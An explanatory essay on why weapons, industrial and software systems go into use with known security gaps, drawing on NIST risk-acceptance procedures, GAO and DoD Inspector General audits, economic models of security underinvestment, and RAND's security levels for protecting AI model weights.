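# Why high-stakes systems ship with known security gaps and what that predicts for AI deployment

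## What it means to field a system with a known security gap

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported that one weapon programme had fixed only 1 of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier security test had found. A later test team used the same weaknesses to take control of the system.

People responsible for weapons, railways, industrial plants and large software services have often known about security weaknesses in these systems before they went into use. The obvious explanations are haste, money, and old equipment that a repair would break. How much these explain matters for the companies that train the most capable AI models. Those companies also have deadlines and budgets, and they hold files that a thief needs to copy only once.

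### Known gaps, unknown flaws and accepted risks

A known gap is a security weakness that a system's builder, buyer or operator knew about, or had been warned about, when the system went into use or while it stayed in use. The programme with 20 weaknesses clearly meets the knowledge part of this definition but may not meet the use part, because the tests that GAO reviewed took place during development, and GAO cautions that a programme can still fix a weakness before it fields the weapon (puts it into real use). A clearer case in the same audit is that some weapons already in service run with known weaknesses, possibly for long periods, because their operators need a long time to test and install patches (software fixes).

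An unknown flaw is one that nobody on the defending side has found. It needs a different explanation from a known flaw, usually that searching is hard or that nobody searched enough. The distinction is less clear when a builder prefers not to look. Test agencies told GAO that before about 2014, programme offices tried to avoid security assessments, arguing that their weapons had no security requirements to assess.

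Sometimes engineers know about a flaw but the person who decides whether to field the system does not. The flaw still counts as a known gap because people in the organisation know about it. But nobody weighed the danger against the benefit before fielding the system, so any account of the decision that assumes someone did will be wrong. When a gap is formally accepted, the person in charge has read about the weakness and signed for it, but many known gaps never go through this step.

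### How an organisation decides to live with a gap

The US government has a written procedure for the decision, the *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). It comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards for federal agencies. The Pentagon had adopted a version of the framework in 2014, and the Department of Commerce's *Security and Privacy Assessment & Authorization Handbook* (2025) follows the same numbered tasks. In September 2025 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, announced its own replacement (Department of War, 2025). Mark Pomerleau's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* quotes the department's complaint that the old process relied too much on "static checklists and manual processes". The older framework still shows most clearly where a gap can stay open.

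The people responsible for a system first write down what protection it needs. NIST acknowledges that these needs are negotiated and "inherently subjective". A weakness that no requirement covers can pass through every later check without anyone having to explain it. Officials told GAO that many current weapons had no high-level cybersecurity requirements when their programmes began.

An assessor then tests the protections, which NIST calls controls, and reports what is missing or does not work. The owner can fix the easy items at once and ask for a retest. The owner can also attach a rebuttal, but the original findings stay on file. A gap can stay open because the owner doubts the finding. Some programme officials told GAO that their tests were unrealistic because the testers had more information and access than an enemy would. Test organisations replied that the extra access makes up for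 a real enemy having far more money and no deadline.

Findings that remain go into a plan of action and milestones. Each entry lists a task, the resources for it, a completion date, and whether the recommended time to finish is before or after the system receives permission to operate. An entry marked "after" is a known gap with a promised repair date.

Next, one senior person, the authorising official, reads the file and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, balancing security against the organisation's mission. Deciding to use a system despite a listed weakness is called risk acceptance. Under NIST's rules, only the authorising official can make this decision, and they cannot delegate it. They can also refuse permission. Once the official accepts a weakness as residual risk, the owner no longer has to list it in the repair plan. The weakness stays in the assessment report and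 the owner has to monitor it, but it no longer has a repair date. Permission normally expires, so the decision has to be reviewed, although NIST lets an agency drop the expiry date if it monitors the system continuously.

An owner can make a known gap easier to accept by adding a compensating control, a protection used in place of the proper repair, such as keeping an unpatched machine off the internet. Such a control works only if the belief behind it is correct. Several programme officials felt that weapons were safer than other systems and noted that weapons typically had no direct internet connection, but GAO points out that attackers can also get in through radio and radar receivers.

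A security gap can stay open even after everyone agrees on a repair. Officials from one programme said they were supposed to install patches within 21 days of release, but that fully testing a patch could take months. Some deployed weapons can receive new software only when they return to particular places.

NIST wrote all this for federal agencies. A private company can make the same decision in a meeting without anyone signing for it, so commercial products usually have a less complete record of who knew what than weapons do.

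### Five candidate causes

Schedule pressure is the loss of money, lives or competitive position that would come from putting a system into use later. Good evidence for it would be a document from that period showing that someone weighed fixing the gap against meeting the deployment date, or a gap that closes once that date moves. A gap that is still open ten years after the rush ended was probably left open for some other reason, at least for most of that time.

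Backward compatibility is the need for a new or repaired system to keep working with the installed base, the equipment and software already in use. If a builder has a repair, uses it wherever both ends of a connection are new, and leaves it off where one end is old, that strongly suggests the builder kept the weakness for compatibility. A connection to old equipment is weaker evidence. GAO warns that older weapons can endanger newer and better protected ones that connect to them, which shows how a weakness spreads but not that anyone kept it for compatibility.

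Cost here means the money and labour the repair itself requires, as distinct from the cost of delay. In practice the two overlap, since a six-month repair also requires six months of wages. Cost also depends on when the work is done. GAO found that adding security late in development, or after deployment, is harder and more expensive than designing it in. A refused budget request would be evidence that cost kept the gap open, and so would a repair that went ahead as soon as the price fell or another party paid. It also matters whose losses the decision-maker counts. If an attack would mostly harm other people (what economists call an externality), a repair can look too expensive to the company even when it would prevent more harm than it costs.

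Mistaken beliefs about attackers are errors in the threat model, the statement of which attackers and methods a system is meant to withstand. The builder may think that nobody would bother to attack, or that an attack needs skills and equipment only a few states have. Documents written before the first attack are the best evidence of what the builder believed, because afterwards everyone has a reason to say they could not have known. If a public demonstration of an attack leads to a repair while the budget and the deadline stay the same, a mistaken belief had probably prevented the repair until then.

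The last possible cause is divided responsibility, where no one person has the knowledge, duty and authority to make the repair. Officials who assessed weapons across the Pentagon told GAO they could not share what they learned about specific weaknesses with other programmes. In the programme with 20 weaknesses, officials said they had a solution and blamed contractor error for its absence. Letters in which each party assigns the problem to another would support this explanation, as would a repair made soon after one body received both the duty and the money.

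These causes can act together, so a single stated reason rarely explains a decision fully. An official who accepts a gap in order to meet a date may do so only because he thinks no attacker will find it. If either the date or the belief changed, he might decide differently. The five causes also don't cover everything. Staff at most of the programmes and test organisations that GAO visited had trouble hiring and keeping people with the right skills, partly because private firms pay much more. This is partly a matter of cost, but officials also described a shortage of people who understand both security and a particular weapon.

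### What each kind of evidence can show

Economic models can show that releasing a product early with weak security is profitable under stated assumptions, but not that any particular company reasoned that way. Government auditors can see records that outsiders cannot and ask officials for their reasons, but their samples can be small. GAO interviewed nine programme offices, which it chose by judgement, and withheld the names of the weapons. Its audit is therefore strong evidence that the problem exists but weak evidence about which cause is most common.

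Case histories with dated documents best establish who knew what, and when. But people mostly write them about failures, so they are little help in estimating how often known gaps turn out to be harmless. Comparisons come closer to showing cause and effect. If a company changes one thing and its behaviour changes, that thing looks important, provided nothing else changed in the same year. Surveys collect the reasons people are willing to give. Experiments on developers can isolate a single factor, but they use small tasks that aren't part of a real product. AI companies' own disclosures are often the only source on their security, and the companies have the most to lose by being candid.

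### Model weights and RAND's five security levels

The comparison with AI depends largely on model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without its owner's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a report from the non-profit research organisation RAND, cites training costs of 78 million dollars for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly 200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids the training cost, and running a finished model costs, by RAND's estimate, less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. The thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure it has before training, but this is harder to keep secret than the weights, and an expert might work it out from them.

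The theft of weights is also very hard to undo. A company can replace a stolen password or patch an exploited program, but it can't recall a copied file. It may not even learn of the theft, because, as SecurityWeek observes, an intruder can take the weights without altering the original. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, notes that a developer is less able to monitor a model when people run it on their own machines. It adds that large models are more likely to need commercial data centres, which affects whether legal demands to take a model down can work. So the owner of a very large stolen model might have some recourse against an ordinary criminal, but hardly any against a foreign state. RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly.

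A promised repair date offers less protection when the security gap exposes a model's weights. For many systems, a repair in June ends an exposure that began in January. But if somebody copies the weights in March, the June repair protects only later models.

RAND's scale sorts protection for model weights by the kind of attacker it should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

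| Level | What a system at this level withstands | Attackers this covers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateur attempts | Many hobbyist hackers, and experienced ones who attack at random |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals who make a moderate effort or have no specific target | Many professional individuals, and capable groups when the target is a low priority |
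| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees and industrial spies |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Many leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, which can run such operations more than 100 times a year |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The handful of operations that the most capable states put first |

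The claim weakens at SL5, from "likely" to "plausibly". The threat model includes insiders only from SL3 up, though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with frontier AI laboratories and government partners, is an attempt to specify the controls SL5 would need. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up that keeps the five definitions, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write that most frontier developers might already be carrying out the lower-level measures.

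The scale is based on expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry, AI companies and elsewhere. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

RAND also does not say which level a company ought to reach, so an AI developer's shortfall on the scale is a known gap only in relation to a particular attacker. A company that expects a foreign intelligence service to try to steal its weights, and knows that its defences would stop only criminals, has a known gap for as long as it keeps the model in use. A company with the same defences that has never considered that attacker, and has not been warned, has a mistaken threat model instead.

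## Economic models of early release and underinvestment in security

A company can know exactly where its product is weak, judge its attackers correctly, and still make more money by selling the product without fixing it. Economists have described several ways this can happen. In most of them, either the seller correctly calculates its own profit but ignores other people's losses, or the buyer can't tell a secure product from an insecure one.

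### Misplaced liability

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared banks in countries with different rules for disputed cash-machine withdrawals. In the United States, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, so the banks became careless and stayed that way until fraud was widespread. American banks had much less fraud, even though they spent less on security. The countries no doubt differed in other ways, but low security spending can't explain why the European banks had more fraud.

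Anderson's general rule is to expect problems when the party able to protect a system is not the party that suffers if the protection fails. The harm is then an externality. Anderson credits the economist Hal Varian with the example that computer owners might happily pay $100 for software that protects their own machines but would hardly pay $1 to stop criminals from using those machines to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey by Anderson and Moore, repeats a comparison between the owner of an insecure computer and someone who burns a coal fire without paying for the harm from the smoke.

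Making vendors pay for the damage from security flaws has drawbacks. In the model of *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies*, a vendor that must cover its customers' losses tends to set prices so that fewer people use the product, which limits what it might owe. The paper favours security standards where zero-day attacks (attacks on a flaw before a patch exists) are unlikely, and sharing the cost of patching where the risk is higher. *The Effect of Liability and Patch Release on Software Security* finds that whether liability works depends heavily on how much losses vary between customers. Placing liability on the wrong party can therefore lead to known security gaps, even if making vendors fully liable would be a poor remedy.

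### Buyers who cannot judge security

If customers could see how secure a product was, they would pay less for an insecure one, so the seller would bear some of their expected losses. Anderson uses George Akerlof's model of the used-car market to show what happens when they can't tell. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers would at first offer the average, $2,000. But nobody would sell a good car at that price, and once buyers noticed, the price would fall to $1,000 and only bad cars would be sold. Similarly, a software company that spends an extra year on security may be unable to charge for it, and a gap that the seller knows about may not reduce sales as long as buyers are unaware of it.

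Independent evaluation could help, but Anderson thinks it matters who pays for it. Under the Orange Book, an American scheme, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. Under ITSEC, the European equivalent, vendors paid for the evaluation, as they later did under the Common Criteria. This gave them a reason to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputed cases and did not find the Common Criteria approach satisfactory in any of them. Disputed cases are not a fair sample, though, because evaluations that go well rarely require an outside expert.

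Customers fail to punish insecure products because they cannot see how secure a product is. Harm to strangers is a separate problem, because even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay extra to keep somebody else's website up.

### Network effects and the value of being first

An operating system becomes more useful as more people use it. It costs a lot to write and almost nothing to copy, and switching is expensive for customers who have built their work around it. Anderson argues that markets like this tend to end up with one dominant firm, so releasing a product early can be worth more than releasing a good one. He calls the resulting policy of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational in many such markets.

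The same economics affects what a company builds as well as when it releases it. A new platform needs other firms to write programs for it, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson uses this to explain why Microsoft shipped Windows 95 and 98 with little or no security support. Windows NT did have access controls, but most programs ran with administrator privileges, which often made the controls irrelevant. A later release date would not have removed this incentive. Adding security later is also difficult, because programs written for a permissive system may stop working when its owner tightens the rules.

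A vendor has less incentive to keep the promise about version 3 when its customers can't easily leave, and the danger may have grown by then. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) built a model around the observation that a larger network gives hackers more reason to look for weaknesses. Attackers may therefore ignore a gap at launch but exploit it once the product is widely used.

### Selling first and fixing later

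*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a software firm that chooses when to release a product with bugs and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. The model assumes that a patch has a fixed cost, because the firm pays to develop it once and can supply it to another customer for effectively nothing. *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting* (August and Niculescu, 2013) describes total sales in this model as depending on the release date and the level of patching.

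These assumptions favour early release, because the firm can sell a buggier product now and patch it later, spreading the cost of the patch over more customers. A maker of physical goods has to repair each copy separately, so a larger market doesn't reduce its repair cost per customer. With comparable costs, a software monopolist therefore releases a product with more bugs than a physical-goods monopolist would, but invests more in fixing it after the sale.

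In *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later than would be best for society, and with fewer bugs, contrary to the usual complaint that software companies release too early. A likely reason is that the monopolist collects only part of what customers gain from having the product sooner. It then has too little reason to hurry, and spends the extra time removing bugs that customers would rather have put up with for a while.

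An earlier version of the paper, *Sell First Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003), also covers competition between two firms. The firm whose product offers customers more value always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its product has more bugs at first, but customers can use it sooner and the firm invests more in patching, so competition does not necessarily leave customers worse off.

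A known gap at release therefore does not prove that the seller released too early. But the model covers bugs in general, and attackers can use some security weaknesses to harm people other than the buyer. In those cases the socially best release date moves later, possibly later than the date the monopolist would choose. The argument also assumes that a patch can undo the harm, which is not true when files have been stolen.

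August and Niculescu list further trade-offs. An early release gives a product more time on the market before it becomes outdated, and users' error reports make bugs cheaper to find. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day. But users also suffer attacks and poor performance, the firm loses goodwill, and customers adopt the product more slowly. Error reports mostly help find flaws that the builder doesn't yet know about, so this benefit better explains why products ship with unknown flaws than why they ship with known gaps.

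### How much a firm should spend on protection

Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a given set of information. L is the money lost in a successful attack multiplied by the probability that someone attempts one. The vulnerability, v, is the probability that an attempt succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The expected loss is therefore vL. If the firm spends an amount z, the probability of success falls from v to S(z, v), and the firm's expected net benefit is

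[v − S(z, v)]L − z

Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the vulnerability by less than the dollar before it, and that no amount of spending removes it completely. They also assume the firm is risk-neutral, so it treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million like a certain loss of $1 million. Under these assumptions, the firm should stop spending when one more dollar would reduce its expected loss by only one dollar.

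They then calculated the optimal spending for two families of curves, S = v/(az + 1)^b and S = v^(az + 1), where a and b measure how effectively spending improves security. In both families, optimal spending is always below 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. With b = 1 in the first family, it never exceeds 25%. The trade blog Active Cyber (2026) still describes the model as a widely applied benchmark for rational investment and cites the 37% figure.

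Gordon and Loeb left open whether the bound applied to every curve that fits their assumptions, and Willemson showed in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) that it does not. Kjell Hausken had already published counterexamples, but these changed the original assumptions considerably. Willemson kept the assumptions and found curves for which the best spending comes arbitrarily close to 50% of the expected loss. Dropping the requirement that the second derivative of S be continuous raises the figure to nearly 100%.

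Willemson began with threats that a finite sum can remove completely. Suppose, with invented figures, that the expected loss is $100 million, a full repair costs $95 million, and each dollar spent on the repair removes an equal share of the vulnerability. The firm should then spend the whole $95 million. Many known gaps resemble this case more than Gordon and Loeb's smooth curves, because the repair has a price and a half-finished repair may do little. The 37% figure comes from two convenient families of curves, and Willemson sees no reason to assume that either matches a real system.

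In the second family, when a = 0.00001 per dollar and L = $400,000, the best spending is zero if v is below about 0.1, because the information is already fairly safe, and also if v is above about 0.7, because useful protection would cost too much. A well-informed firm may therefore rationally spend nothing on securing its most vulnerable system.

Anderson gives a related reason why finding and fixing bugs may achieve little. He imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests for ten million hours finds about 10,000, so there is only a 1% chance that the defender has found the attacker's bug. (Anderson prints 100,000 and 10%, both ten times too high on his own assumptions.) The argument is much weaker for a known gap, because somebody has already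 found it and an attacker may well find it too.

### Two worked examples of private and social loss

All the figures in both examples are invented. The first uses Gordon and Loeb's first family with b = 1 and a = 0.05 per $1 million. Measuring money in millions of dollars, the company wants to minimise its spending plus the expected loss that remains:

z + vL/(0.05z + 1)

The sum is smallest when (0.05z + 1)² = 0.05vL, which gives z = (√(0.05vL) − 1)/0.05.

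Suppose the company's own expected loss from a breach is $100 million. Its best spending on security is about $25 million, which reduces that expected loss to about $45 million. If the expected loss to everyone, including the company, is $10 billion, the best spending is about $427 million.

A company that counts only its own losses spends $25 million on security and leaves society with an expected loss of about $4.5 billion. Spending the other $402 million would reduce that loss by about $4 billion, or ten dollars for every dollar spent, but would save the company only about $40 million, or ten cents per dollar. The company in this example underinvests even though it is not in a hurry and is not mistaken about the attackers.

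Gordon and Loeb did not intend the model for catastrophic losses or protecting national assets, because its assumption of risk-neutrality is unrealistic in those cases. They note that a risk-averse decision-maker would spend more, so the $427 million figure is probably too low.

In the second example, a security control would delay a release by three months, and the company would lose $200 million in revenue each month. The control would cut the yearly probability of a breach from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost the company $2 billion and society as a whole $50 billion.

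| | Company's own loss | Loss to society |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if a breach happens | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected loss avoided per year (6% of the line above) | $120 million | $3 billion |
| Cost of the three-month delay | $600 million | $600 million |
| Better choice over one year | Release without the control | Wait for the control |

Over one year, waiting is profitable only if a breach would cost the company more than $10 billion. If the control stayed useful for five years, the company would roughly break even by waiting, so a firm that plans far ahead might install it without outside pressure. The $600 million is only a rough guide to what society loses from the delay. Revenue that moves to a rival is not lost to society, but some customers may lose more by waiting than they would have paid.

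The company could also release at once and install the control three months later. The chance of a breach in those months is about 2.5%, for an expected loss of $50 million to the company and $1.25 billion to society. Waiting is still better for society, but the company has even less reason to wait. A seller can therefore sincerely promise an early repair and still impose too large a risk on everyone else.

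### A race in which rivals trade safety for speed

In both examples the company ignores harm to others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, showed that competitors may cut precautions even when a disaster would be as bad for them as for their rivals. They designed the model for a race to build the first powerful AI but say it can also apply to other technologies where finishing first brings a large advantage.

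Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so every precaution slows a team down. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team, where e is enmity, while a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0, a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

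Suppose n teams have capabilities drawn uniformly from 0 to μ, and no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, where s is the safety level, equal to the chance of avoiding disaster, and e is the enmity between teams. The cut also makes disaster more likely if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if μ/(en) is 1 or more. With μ = 1 and e = 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, it is 80%. If enmity is 0.5 instead, two teams choose full safety.

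More information can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the chance of disaster is zero when neither team knows either team's capability. It rises to about 33% when each team knows only its own, and to about 42% when both know each other's as well, because a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. But when capability matters little and enmity is low, public information can be safer than private information.

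The race model makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the race happens once and has a single winner, that only the winner's safety matters, and that no regulator or agreement between the teams can change the outcome. In *AI arms race*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that teams may need some kinds of safety to be effective, and suggested adding a government regulator to the model. The single-winner assumption also does not fit theft well, because a thief can steal a valuable AI model from a company in second place. The race model applies best to security measures that take time and whose failure would hurt every competitor.

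### What the models predict

If security gaps persist because the wrong party bears the loss, shifting the loss to the party that can fix them should close them, even if the technology and its price stay the same. The later change in liability for card fraud is a test of this prediction. Hidden quality should matter less where buyers can test a product themselves, and more where the vendor chooses and pays the evaluator. Experiments on programmers can separate the effect of asking them for security from the effect of paying them for it.

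*Sell First, Fix Later* implies that products with cheap remote updates should ship with more bugs, and get more attention after release, than products whose owners must bring each copy in for repair. It would count against the patching explanation if the two kinds of product shipped with similar numbers of bugs, or if sellers abandoned the easily updated ones. Anderson's account of network effects predicts that firms will rush most while a market is still open, and that security will improve once one firm has won it.

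Models differ in the effects they predict from competition. The race model implies less caution as rivals get closer, while in the model with two software firms, earlier release comes with more patching. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, tested the effect on patching by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of vendors. They found evidence that the time a vendor takes to patch is affected both by rivals and by firms in other markets that share the flaw. The study covers repairs after release, so it can't show whether competition made the original products less secure.

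### What the models leave out

The decision-maker in these models usually has accurate beliefs about attackers, but real organisations may not. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that there is no simple way to estimate the probability of an attack or of its success. In the first worked example, a company that estimated its own expected loss at $20 million instead of $100 million would spend nothing. An outsider who saw only the missing protection could not tell whether the company had misjudged its own risk or correctly concluded that others would bear the loss.

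A repair can also be worth its price to the company but against the interests of the person who has to approve it. Gordon and Loeb did not model conflicts of interest between senior managers and the head of information security. Anderson points out that managers often buy products they know to be defective from big-name suppliers, because this makes them less likely to be fired when something goes wrong.

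These models are harder to apply to military buyers. If an enemy disables a weapon, the armed forces that bought it lose the battle or the soldiers, whereas the harm from a hijacked home computer falls on strangers. A defence ministry can also test a weapon before accepting it, and it doesn't need to win a consumer market quickly. Misplaced liability and hidden quality should therefore produce fewer known gaps in weapons than in commercial software, unless the same problem exists inside the military, where the office that pays for a repair and the unit that depends on the weapon have different budgets and commanders.

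## What government auditors found in US weapon systems

The Pentagon's test reports contain little evidence that armed forces insist on better security than ordinary software customers do, although the economic models suggest they would. GAO found that nearly every major weapon programme that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had weaknesses serious enough to threaten its mission. Operational tests come late in development, and officials use the results to decide whether to field a weapon.

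### The 2018 audit

The Senate Armed Services Committee requested the audit when the Pentagon was planning to spend about $1.66 trillion on its major weapons. It was GAO's first report specifically on cybersecurity in weapon buying. Over 15 months, the auditors read test reports from 2012 to 2017 for selected weapons and interviewed the military's test organisations, the National Security Agency and nine programme offices. They chose the nine offices to cover every service and include weapons with many connections to others.

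In one test, two people needed an hour to get into a weapon system and a day to take full control of it. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, so the testers looked the password up online and gained administrator rights over that software. One weapon limited what each user could do, but its internal communications were unencrypted, so an ordinary user could read an administrator's username and password off the network and log in with them.

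A Pentagon test official told GAO that the nine seconds testers took to break a password mean little, because an enemy with months to spend would not care whether it took hours or days. The simplicity of the testers' tools is better evidence of weak security. The Pentagon sorts attackers into four tiers (nascent, limited, moderate and advanced), and the testers broke in without using the advanced tier's methods. In some cases, scanning a system was enough to shut down parts of it, and one team had to stop for safety reasons after a scan.

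Operators often failed to notice the test teams. One team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it deliberately made its activity easy to detect. On one weapon, the intrusion alarm correctly detected the testers, but operators had stopped paying attention to it because it was always red. When a team rebooted a different system to imitate an attack, the operators suspected nothing because unexplained crashes were normal.

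Most of these weaknesses would count as known gaps only if the Pentagon fielded the weapon without fixing them, and GAO did not track whether it did. Repeat tests are better evidence that known weaknesses went unfixed. Besides the programme that had fixed 1 of 20 weaknesses, GAO describes another in which testers exploited 10 weaknesses that earlier assessments had identified. According to GAO's 2021 follow-up, the Pentagon's operational test office reported in 2019 that the department was still fielding systems without adequate cybersecurity.

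### The reasons for the weaknesses

The 2018 audit contains several explanations for weaknesses like these, most of them from officials. Each explanation best fits one of the five candidate causes, although some could fit two.

| Reason | Closest cause | Why it fits |
|---|---|---|
| The weapon had no security requirement | Divided responsibility | Nobody had a clear duty to protect it |
| The tests were unrealistic | Mistaken beliefs about attackers | Officials assumed an enemy would know less than the testers |
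| A solution existed but nobody put it in place | Divided responsibility | The programme office blamed its contractor |
| Security costs more when added late | Cost | This is GAO's own explanation, not an official's |
| Skilled staff were scarce | Cost | Private firms paid much more |
| Patches took months to test | Backward compatibility | Changing one component can upset others already in the weapon |

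Until a few years before the audit, the Pentagon's main requirements policy did not require programmes to include resistance to cyberattack among a weapon's key performance parameters, the essential capabilities that reviewers use to judge its progress. Joint Staff officials said that cybersecurity had also been absent from the early comparison of possible designs, so the department could choose the more vulnerable design without knowing it. These missing requirements are the hardest to classify, because a programme manager who ignored security was neglecting something nobody had assigned to him.

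But people decided what the policy would cover, and test officials said many in the department did not believe cybersecurity applied to weapons. At that level, the cause looks more like a mistaken belief about attackers. People held this belief despite repeated warnings. GAO reported in 1996 that attackers had seized control of entire defence systems, many of which supported weapons. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned in 2007 about the department's dependence on software and said in 2013 that the military's own weapons were potential targets.

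Many programme officials told GAO that their systems were secure, including some whose systems had never had a cybersecurity assessment. Officials from one defence agency could not point to any test results and instead listed the controls they had installed. Such a list is weak evidence that a system is secure. The weapon with unencrypted internal communications had the right kind of access control, but an ordinary user could still get around it.

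Secrecy also keeps people who could fix a weakness from learning about it. The Pentagon typically classifies weaknesses in fielded weapons as Top Secret or higher. Some operators and defenders don't have the clearance to read about weaknesses in the systems they run, and some Navy ships have nowhere to store documents classified at that level. Experts told GAO that designers can repeat a flawed design in a new weapon because they never learned of the trouble it caused elsewhere. GAO accepts that secrecy has a purpose, since a list of weaknesses would be very useful to an enemy.

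The pay gap makes the staffing explanation plausible. GAO cites a 2014 RAND estimate that the most skilled security specialists could earn more than $200,000 to $250,000 a year, far above the Pentagon's pay scale. The account of the uninstalled solution is less well supported. Officials said that "for some reason" nobody had implemented it, and GAO does not give the contractor's version.

The 2018 audit provides no direct evidence that anyone left a particular weakness open to meet a deadline, and none of the reasons in the table is a delivery date. Schedule pressure may still have contributed, because reviewers judge weapon programmes partly on their schedules, and an official may prefer to blame a missing requirement rather than admit to rushing.

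### Contracts that left security out

A missing requirement has more lasting effects once a contract is written without it, because the contractor only has to deliver what the contract specifies. The Pentagon states in its guidance, "if it is not in the contract, do not expect to get it".

In March 2021, GAO published a study of five programmes building a radar, an anti-jamming system, a ship, a ground vehicle and a missile. All five had awarded their first contracts in 2015 and 2016, after the Pentagon adopted its version of the risk management framework. Three of the contracts had no cybersecurity requirements when awarded. One programme had written a cybersecurity strategy describing how it would choose its security controls, but left security out of the statement of work, the system specification and the list of deliverables.

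The programmes later added security requirements to three of the contracts. In two, the addition was a general instruction to follow Pentagon cybersecurity policy. Contractors told GAO they often saw phrases such as "be cyber resilient" and could not tell from them what to design. Requirements unrelated to security were much more exact. One contract specified how much vibration the system had to withstand during transport by air, land and sea, with separate figures for jet and propeller aircraft. It also covered dust, sand and fungus.

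GAO also checked whether the contracts gave the government a clear basis for rejecting a contractor's work. For example, a contractor has failed if the contract requires a vehicle to reach 60 miles per hour and it only reaches 55. None of the contracts had an equivalent test for cybersecurity when the programmes awarded them, and GAO found none that specified how the government would check the security work. GAO could not fully assess one contract because its security requirements were in a classified document.

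GAO's interviews suggest several reasons for the omissions. The framework dated from 2014, but the services did not issue their own instructions for it until between December 2016 and April 2019, and three of the five programmes waited for those instructions before using it. Security is also harder to measure than speed, and one programme office that tried to write performance-based requirements could not agree terms with its contractor. An official at the Naval Air Systems Command, which buys naval aircraft, said that the cybersecurity staff on weapon programmes typically have no experience or training in contracting. The people who understood the danger therefore often did not know how to write a contract.

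Leaving a security requirement out of a contract can later look like a cost or schedule problem. If the government adds the requirement after awarding the contract, it may have to give the contractor more time and money. An official who then leaves the gap open can truthfully say that the fix is too expensive or would take too long, even though the gap originally arose because nobody asked for the protection.

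### Missile-defence sites

The DoD Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal auditor, examined networks that held technical information about missile defence, such as engineering drawings and source code, rather than the weapons themselves. Congress ordered the audit after the Missile Defense Agency's director told it in 2016 that he was worried about threats to systems holding this information. For *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018), auditors visited 5 of the 104 sites that managed the information and tested the classified networks there.

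The auditors found that none of the five sites consistently kept written reasons for giving people access. Three did not always require more than a password to log in, three had not consistently fixed known network flaws, and three did not properly protect or monitor data on removable media such as discs and USB drives. At one site, the classified network had no system for detecting intruders.

The unrepaired flaws included one first identified in 1990, another in 2013 and a third in 2016. The sites may have learned of them later, but their own network scans had detected all three by February 2018, and the flaws were still there in April. An official at one of the audited organisations said its rule was to repair critical flaws within 7 days and other serious ones within 30.

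One of the five sites had put its remaining flaws into a repair plan with a completion date. The three sites with serious unrepaired flaws had left many or all of them out of their plans and could not explain why. One had accepted the risk of some flaws but had no documents to justify the decision. These flaws remained unrepaired with no sign that a responsible official had compared the danger with the cost of repair.

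The DoD Inspector General did record reasons for other weaknesses, and in several cases the reader can test them against what happened next:

- One site let new users log in with only a password for up to 14 business days, until they began using their smart cards. The auditors found 34 people who had gone well past this limit, some by as much as seven years. During the audit, the administrator changed 33 of the 34 accounts to require a card and could not say why nobody had done so earlier. Cost is a poor explanation for a gap that one person could close by changing account settings.
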